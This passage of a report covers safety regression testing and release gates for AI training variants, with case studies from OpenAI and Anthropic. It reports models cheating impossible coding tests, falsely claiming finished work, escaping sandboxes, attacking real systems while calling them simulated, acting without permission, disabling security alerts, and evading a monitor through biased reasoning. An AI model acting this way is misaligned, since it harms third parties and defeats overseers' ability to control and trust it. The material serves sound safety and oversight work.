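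To show that this happens in fewer than 1% of such projects, a developer needs about 300 attempts without a failure, by the rule of three. Running them all at once on 300 machines takes 12 hours, and adding more machines would not shorten that. At $400 per attempt, the price of one PaperBench attempt with OpenAI's older model o1, testing each variant would cost $120,000.

The delay matters most when agents have to learn from the results. If testing takes 48 hours to reveal a fault, agents that produce three variants an hour will have proposed 144 more before the first result arrives. Five repairs, each based on the previous result, would take ten days. The developer could try all five at once, but then none could build on the others' results.

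Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research will therefore progress more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest looking for cheap, short measures that predict the results of long runs, and training a model to forecast which repairs will work so that only promising ones get a long test. Faster chips would also help by letting a model do the same steps in less time. Developers could also start a test halfway through a project by giving the model an invented history of earlier work, although the model might behave differently if the history looks false.

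The developer needs to check all of these shortcuts against real long runs, and to repeat the check from time to time because agents could overfit to the short test.

Setup and review add to the delay. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a test that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but in practice the process takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. Testing hundreds of similar variants in the same setup would eliminate some of that work, but people would still have to review the suspect runs.

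### Cheap tests first

The usual answer to these costs is to divide the tests into tiers. Flash-HELM, a cheaper version of a broad language-model benchmark, first gives every model a rough test and then spends most of its computing on the top candidates. For training variants, a tiered design could work like this:

1. Every variant takes short tests of single prompts, general capability and over-refusal. These take minutes and involve no people.
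2. Variants that pass, and that improve the capability the agent was working on, take hidden tests, long conversations with an auditor model and agent tasks lasting about an hour. A person then audits them. Only a variant that passes this tier can become the new baseline.
3. Release candidates take the full evaluation, including agent runs that last for days and attempts by experts to make the model misbehave.

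Suppose the tiers cost $2, $800 and $10,000 per variant. If 1,000 variants go through the first tier, 50 the second and two the third, the total is $62,000. Running all three tiers on every variant would cost $10.8 million. Only 0.15 variants an hour reach the auditors, who can handle 0.75 an hour, so the queue also disappears.

Large developers already do something similar. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI's safety framework combines scalable automated evaluations with deeper expert assessments. The article also describes an Anthropic paper of 13 November 2026, which argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. The first tier would consist mostly of such tests, so it would pass many variants whose faults appear only as a conversation develops.

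A developer should therefore also run the second tier of tests on a few randomly chosen variants that passed the first, even if their capability scores are poor. Otherwise it will learn what the first tier misses in the highest-scoring variants but not in the rest.

### When the tiers miss the same faults

Suppose the three tiers would pass 15%, 20% and 10% of all unacceptable variants if each tested them alone. If the tiers make unrelated mistakes, the share that passes all three is

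0.15 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.3%

Now suppose that 8% of unacceptable variants have a fault that none of the tiers can detect, perhaps because the same LLM judge grades all of them. The tiers' separate false-pass rates stay the same, so they must be better at detecting the other 92%, of which they pass about 7.6%, 13.0% and 2.2%. The overall rate is then

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.076 × 0.130 × 0.022 ≈ 8%

That is about 27 times the rate for independent tiers. About four of 50 unacceptable variants would pass every tier, and adding more tiers with the same blind spot would not stop them.

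The overlap also makes the later tiers look more effective than they are. If a developer tested the second tier on a representative set of faulty models, it would pass 20% of them. But the first tier removes most of the easy cases, so the second would pass about 59% of the faulty models that reach it, and the third would pass about 90% of those that reach it. Measuring each tier on faulty models that passed the previous tier is more informative.

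The design also delays the discovery of faults that only long tests reveal. By the time a release candidate fails the third tier, the agents may have built hundreds of variants from its ancestors. A developer can limit the damage by running a long test on the current baseline every week or so, without waiting for a release.

### Choosing tests at Google and Facebook

Large software companies faced a similar shortage of testing capacity about a decade ago. Memon, Gao and colleagues reported in *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (2017) that even Google could not test every code change individually. Only about 63,000 of the 5.5 million tests they studied ever failed, so most of the computing went to confirming that code still worked.

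Facebook trained a model on past results to predict which tests a change was likely to fail, and ran only those. Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues reported in *Predictive Test Selection* (2019) that this halved the computing cost of testing changes. The system still caught over 95% of individual test failures. It caught an even higher share of faulty changes, over 99.9%, because a faulty change often fails several tests.

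A developer could train a similar predictor on the safety results of earlier variants, but it would probably work less well. Software engineers can trace which parts of a program depend on a changed file, whereas a change to a training recipe can affect any behaviour. The predictions would also be least reliable for new kinds of change, which need testing most. Using the predictor to decide which tests to run first, or which variants need extra tests, would be safer than using it to skip tests.

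Google also measured how often tests give different results on the same code, which engineers call flakiness. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result. Nearly 16% of tests were flaky to some degree, and 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. One of Google's remedies was to report a flaky test as failing only if it failed three times in a row.

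That remedy would be dangerous at a safety gate. Almost every test of a language model is flaky, so the remedy would in effect give every rejected variant two more chances to pass.

### Whether judgement can keep up

The optimistic view is that testing can grow with research because AI systems can do both. In the study by Chen and colleagues, software tested every approved submission, and agents cost far less per hour than human researchers. People may also still be able to check the results. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that much alignment research is experimental and resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating.

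*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that the most important judgements can't be automated so easily. Bowkis and colleagues deliberately set aside the possibility that agents sabotage the work. Their argument has four steps:

1. To decide whether a new model is safe, someone has to combine many results into an overall probability that it isn't secretly pursuing its own goals.
2. This requires judging how far each test predicts real behaviour and how far the results depend on shared assumptions. There are no clear criteria for either, and people make systematic mistakes.
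3. Training agents on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the rest. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers feel pressure to hurry.
4. Other sciences eventually correct such mistakes through further experiments. In this case a developer might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous model.

They give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is safe. The combined evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but if all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, the model could be much more dangerous than the papers suggest. The calculation with three tiers shows the same effect on a smaller scale.

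Some of their evidence is about current models. They cite results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such work in 29%. They concede that many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their prediction that errors will become harder to spot is plausible but unconfirmed.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that a lack of tasks with safe feedback could keep alignment research from being automated as fast as capability research. A developer can safely let a model program to find out whether it has improved, but giving it real power to find out whether it would misuse that power is unsafe.

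The two views conflict less over regression testing than over alignment research in general. A test for a known fault has a clear result, and developers can probably expand such testing as fast as they can pay for it. Deciding whether the suite covers the faults that matter requires the kind of judgement Bowkis and colleagues describe. If agents produce ten times as many variants, developers can run the suite ten times as often, but their ability to notice what it lacks won't grow at the same rate.

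### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators already have trouble keeping up with finished models, which are far fewer than training variants. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. Larger tests also cost more. To build a harder hacking test responsibly, one company would have to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

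These accounts come from the evaluators, who have an interest in better access. But METR acknowledges that it has limited capacity and skips some models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took four people 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. At that pace, an 11-week assessment can easily be out of date before it is published.

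More money would solve only part of the problem. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and that the field has too few qualified people. He also argues that auditors need access to staff more than to documents, because getting a million documents is no more useful to them than getting none.

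Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release is too late because a capable misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal tests. Earlier testing would catch some faults before agents build on them, but a small number of evaluators would have to examine many more models.

### Limiting what agents may change

If testing can't speed up enough, the developer can limit how many variants agents submit. The simplest rule is a cap on the queue. If agents may not submit anything while ten variants are waiting, and auditors complete 0.75 an hour, no variant waits much longer than 13 hours. The pace of research then adjusts to the pace of testing, and the developer can speed up both by adding test capacity.

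A developer can also restrict the kinds of changes an agent can make. Chen and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5 create training data but not new training methods, to keep attempts fast and cheap. The model tried about one solution an hour. Auditors can check changes of one kind more quickly because they know where to look. But even harmless-looking data can weaken a model's refusals, so each variant still needs the full first tier of tests.

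Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the amount that people have to read. Agents would periodically run a few new experiments designed to summarize what a large body of research had shown. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new experiments alone, and more accurate predictions would indicate a better summary. People could examine those few experiments closely. The idea is untested, and a summary can't reveal a fault that all of the original research missed.

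Any limit slows a developer down, and its competitors may not slow down too. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, with outside evaluators to verify it. Rodriguez argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back alone risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. A developer is therefore most likely to raise its own limit when the queue is longest, unless someone outside the research team has to approve any increase.

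## Release decisions and re-testing after release

A model that passes the research gate must still pass the release gate, and developers publish more about release decisions than about their internal tests. Their policies typically call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies differ on which changes require re-testing, and a change that only weakens a model's refusals may not require it.

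### What triggers a new evaluation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a new threshold of dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. This includes small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, after one unreleased model breached Hugging Face's systems and another, Astra, may have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

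In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. Under the framework, OpenAI updates its safety report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Such grounds could include a serious incident or further training that materially changes the model's capabilities. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

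That last exception comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code lets a developer compare a new model with a safe reference model, one risk at a time. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm being assessed. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, allowing for a negligible margin of error, and have no known differences that would foreseeably raise the risk.

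A reference model must either have completed the full risk assessment itself or have been on the market before the Code appeared. A model that skipped the full assessment because it resembled a reference model therefore can't become the next reference. This rule blocks the chain of comparisons that causes bio-creep.

These triggers are better suited to detecting new dangerous abilities than lost safety properties. Suppose a recipe change doubles the share of harmful requests a model complies with but leaves its capabilities unchanged. The model would score the same on a capability benchmark, and under OpenAI's six-month check, unchanged capabilities are enough to make an update unnecessary. OpenAI would still have to act if it had reason to think the risk was no longer acceptable, but it would need its own regression tests to detect the change. Under the framework, OpenAI "may" run lighter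 evaluations when it releases an updated model, but they are optional.

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Both were measured from the last comprehensive assessment, so a long series of small changes would eventually trigger a new one. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, relies instead on risk reports due every three to six months.

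Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, when a model reaches a threshold, the company must prepare a response plan and have its governance bodies review and approve it.

### Which rules reach internal variants

Most of these rules apply mainly to released models. The Preparedness Framework also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the capability frontier. OpenAI applies the governance framework to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. Anthropic's risk reports can also cover internal models. The EU Code expects some lighter testing during development, but the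 full assessment is due only when the model goes on the market.

None of these rules requires a developer to test every variant in a research loop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) comes closest. It requires one safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before public release. A variant that stays in research can become the baseline for hundreds of others without either review.

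A model can do harm without being released. One of the four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026 involved an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.6.

### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had run offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, as well as separate safety tests. It had also run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

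The offline results looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to release the model based on the good test results despite the testers' unease.

OpenAI finished rolling out the new version on 25 April. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

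The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault, since people tend to like a model that agrees with them. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, so the training and the test both favoured responses that users liked. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward, together with changes to memory and newer data, had weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the fault, in a product used by hundreds of millions of people, appears to have come from an interaction of the kind described earlier.

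OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when its metrics look good. Testers' unease deserves less weight if they often feel it about updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI did not publish how often that happens.

### Anthropic's audits and the behaviour they missed

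All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models gained access to real third-party systems. Anthropic is most worried about the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When researchers replayed the transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

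The company describes the underlying faults as biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It had already reported milder forms of both, so the audits had covered these types of fault but not the conditions that brought out their severe forms. No earlier test had combined an exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

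Anthropic has since added three scenarios to its standard pre-release tests. In the first, the model can complete a hacking exercise only by going outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The 2-point difference between the two newer models could easily be due to chance.

The release decision depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Both newer models are much safer than Mythos 5, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 21% and Opus 4.7 scored 22%, so using either as the baseline could have justified rejecting Mythos 5.1. If each model had 150 runs, a gap as large as the one between 21% and 33% would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Anthropic is wary of ranking the models this precisely because the results depend on details of the automated auditor. The auditor also tries to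 provoke bad behaviour, so the scores don't estimate how often it would happen in normal use.

The second scenario tests whether models try to break out of a restricted environment during ordinary technical work. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The third is a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, which no production model carried out. A score of zero can mean the models are safe or the test is too weak, so Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit faulty rewards. That model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, which shows the test can detect at least one kind of unsafe model.

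The new tests share a weakness with the old ones. In every run where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, the model had correctly stated that its surroundings were fake. Anthropic can't tell how the models would act if they mistook a real system for a fake one.

### A small regression that passed

Anthropic also describes a release decision that closely resembles the gates in this report. It trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included some early tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, for instance by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Training for the second left these tasks out and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

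The second version, trained without the boundary tasks, scored slightly worse on the alignment tests. The loss was within the variation Anthropic had previously seen between training runs, and the model scored about as well as its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Staff found the second version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the boundary tasks made models lazy. Anthropic released the second version but now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake.

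In effect, this gate passed a variant unless harm was shown. A non-inferiority test would have required evidence that the loss was small. More test questions alone couldn't have provided that evidence, because the uncertainty came from differences between training runs. Repeating the full training of a frontier model several times would be extremely expensive.

Before a release, a developer could use a cheaper method to find out whether a suspicious small loss comes from the training recipe: continue training from an earlier checkpoint with a changed recipe. Researchers later trained such a branch from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using a broader set of boundary tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the new branch averaged about 2.8. The broader set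 was not the one Anthropic had left out, so the experiment doesn't show what the first version would have scored.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that didn't happen

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, came out. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had regressed in two areas. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it more often went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

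Unlike in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI was measuring the properties that got worse, and it compared the model with the one before it. It then rejected the model despite the commercial cost. The published account gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the model got much worse or only narrowly failed. One rejection also doesn't show how often the release check passes a model that it should reject.

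The faults were also ones that customers would have noticed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the decision as a normal one about a model that wouldn't have been good for users. A developer has less commercial reason to block a model whose fault affects only third parties, or one that has become slightly more likely to help a criminal.

### Testing accepted models again

A pass means only that a model passed the tests that existed at the time. Developers should therefore run each new test on the models already in use, the current research baseline and any older models they keep for comparison. Anthropic ran its new test for biased reasoning on production models going back to Claude 4, and found that the fault had mostly declined over time, although nobody had been tracking it. The company needed those older scores to know that Mythos 5 was worse than the model before it.

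OpenAI turns reproducible failures into evaluations and tracks them across models to spot regressions on known problems, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, a Japanese summary of a company post.

Correcting a test takes less work if the developer has kept the models' answers. If only the LLM judge was wrong, the developer can regrade the saved answers. If the prompts were wrong, the developer has to run each model again on the corrected prompts. In both cases, the developer also needs to recheck the rejected variants, because the faulty test may have excluded some good ones.

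A new test result for one model can also weaken the safety justification for other models that were not given that test. Under the EU Code, if a model loses its status as a safe reference model, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another suitable reference or put its own model through the full process.

### Watching deployed models

Faults too rare to show up in tests before release can still occur often in use. A model that behaves dangerously in one conversation in 100,000 will do so about 100 times a day if it has ten million conversations a day. A monitor that catches half of those cases and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would produce about 50 true alarms and 10,000 false ones a day, so the developer needs a second, more careful stage of review.

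Anthropic's first search of its own records for further incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that turned out to have had internet access, including the fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other sources in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. At one minute per transcript, a person working full time would have needed more than 75 years to do the same review.

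The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the scan, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

Monitors need regression tests too. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident through a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The same biased reasoning had led the model to attack and hidden the attack from the monitor, so the model's own judgment and the monitor were not independent protections.

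OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Since OpenAI built the system after that incident, a new incident is a better test. In September, the system took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

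Monitoring can also reveal faults that nobody would think to test for. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* describes an agent at OpenAI that a user had told not to send Slack messages. The agent applied this instruction to security alerts as well and switched them off. A developer can turn such a case into a regression test the same day.

### Tracing a fault and rolling back

Once a developer finds a faulty change, it has to work out which later models inherited it. Suppose variant 40 in a research run adopted a dataset that taught it to conceal mistakes, and agents built variants 41 to 60 on top of it. A complete log makes those 20 easy to list. But variant 45 may also have written training data for another project, whose models could have the fault without sharing any weights with variant 40. And if variant 50 served as an LLM judge at the gate, every variant it passed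 needs grading again.

Under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a training process should make it easy to identify everything a misaligned model was later used for, including data generation and grading, so that developers can remove its effects.

Finding the original cause can be much harder. Anthropic examined its training data and found no single source for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Milder versions appeared in about 2–3% of the model's training episodes but didn't become more common during training. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, often because a flawed task had no solution. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of those tasks, but it isn't sure that they caused the problem.

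Rolling back means returning to an earlier accepted model. OpenAI could do this within about a day for GPT-4o because it still had the previous version and could run it for all users. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this, since other people keep their copies.

In a research loop, returning to variant 39 would also discard 20 later improvements. The developer can instead retrain with all the accepted changes except the faulty one, but that combination is a new variant and must also pass the gate. OpenAI plans a larger version of this for GPT-6.1 Astra, in which it hopes to keep the base model and repeat the reinforcement learning.

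Before replacing a released model with an earlier one, developers should run the new test on the earlier model. In an Anthropic test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to break out of a restricted environment in 70% of runs, more often than Mythos 5, so going back to Sonnet 4.6 would not have solved the problem.

A developer may also have to stop a model before knowing what to replace it with. After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds.

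### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a written argument, based on evidence, that the risks of using a system for a particular purpose are acceptable. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft.

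The argument would have three main parts: training is unlikely to teach the model to misbehave, the restricted environment would contain any misbehaviour, and monitoring would reveal it in time. Regression tests would mainly support the first. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks a run.

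*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes a proposed process in which someone outside the group that wrote the case prepares a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the developer must be ready to pause every affected run.

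Before OpenAI published its proposal, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticised how AI researchers have adapted safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In other industries, engineers develop a safety case from the start of a design until the system goes out of service. AI researchers mostly use safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests haven't found a serious problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and for which testing is only one part of the safety argument.

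They also object to safety cases that cite a test result for a claim without explaining why the result supports it. "The model passed 500 prompts" doesn't by itself support "the model will refuse dangerous requests". The developer also has to argue that the prompts resemble real requests, that the judge is accurate and that the model didn't recognise the test. A document that leaves this out can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", an exercise that confirms a decision already made.

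The criticism applies well to the Mythos 5 decision. Anthropic's tests showed no clear harm from leaving out the boundary tasks. If the safety case had covered development, Anthropic would have had to explain why a model didn't need training meant to make it respect boundaries, and dissenters might have questioned that explanation in a report. It is uncertain whether that would have changed the decision, because Anthropic had only weak evidence either way at the time.

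OpenAI's proposal answers part of the criticism by making the argument during training. But The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Feakins and colleagues warn against dividing a model's life into separate cases, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. OpenAI's later account of its three stages covers the rest of the process, but the company would still have to connect the arguments for each stage.

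thezvi considers the list far better than current practice, but doubts that completing it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. One worry is that a list of known risks leaves out the unknown ones. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. A research gate could easily adopt that rule, because a variant that tries to leave its restricted environment has failed whether or not it gets out.

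With hundreds of variants a week, nobody can write a safety case for each, so it is more practical to write one for each research run. The case would state which changes agents may make, which tests each variant undergoes and what result would stop the run. Any change outside those limits would need a new argument. Someone also has to check that the case matches what happens. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give outside evaluators access to checkpoints, training data and staff. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and another evaluator, Transluce, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
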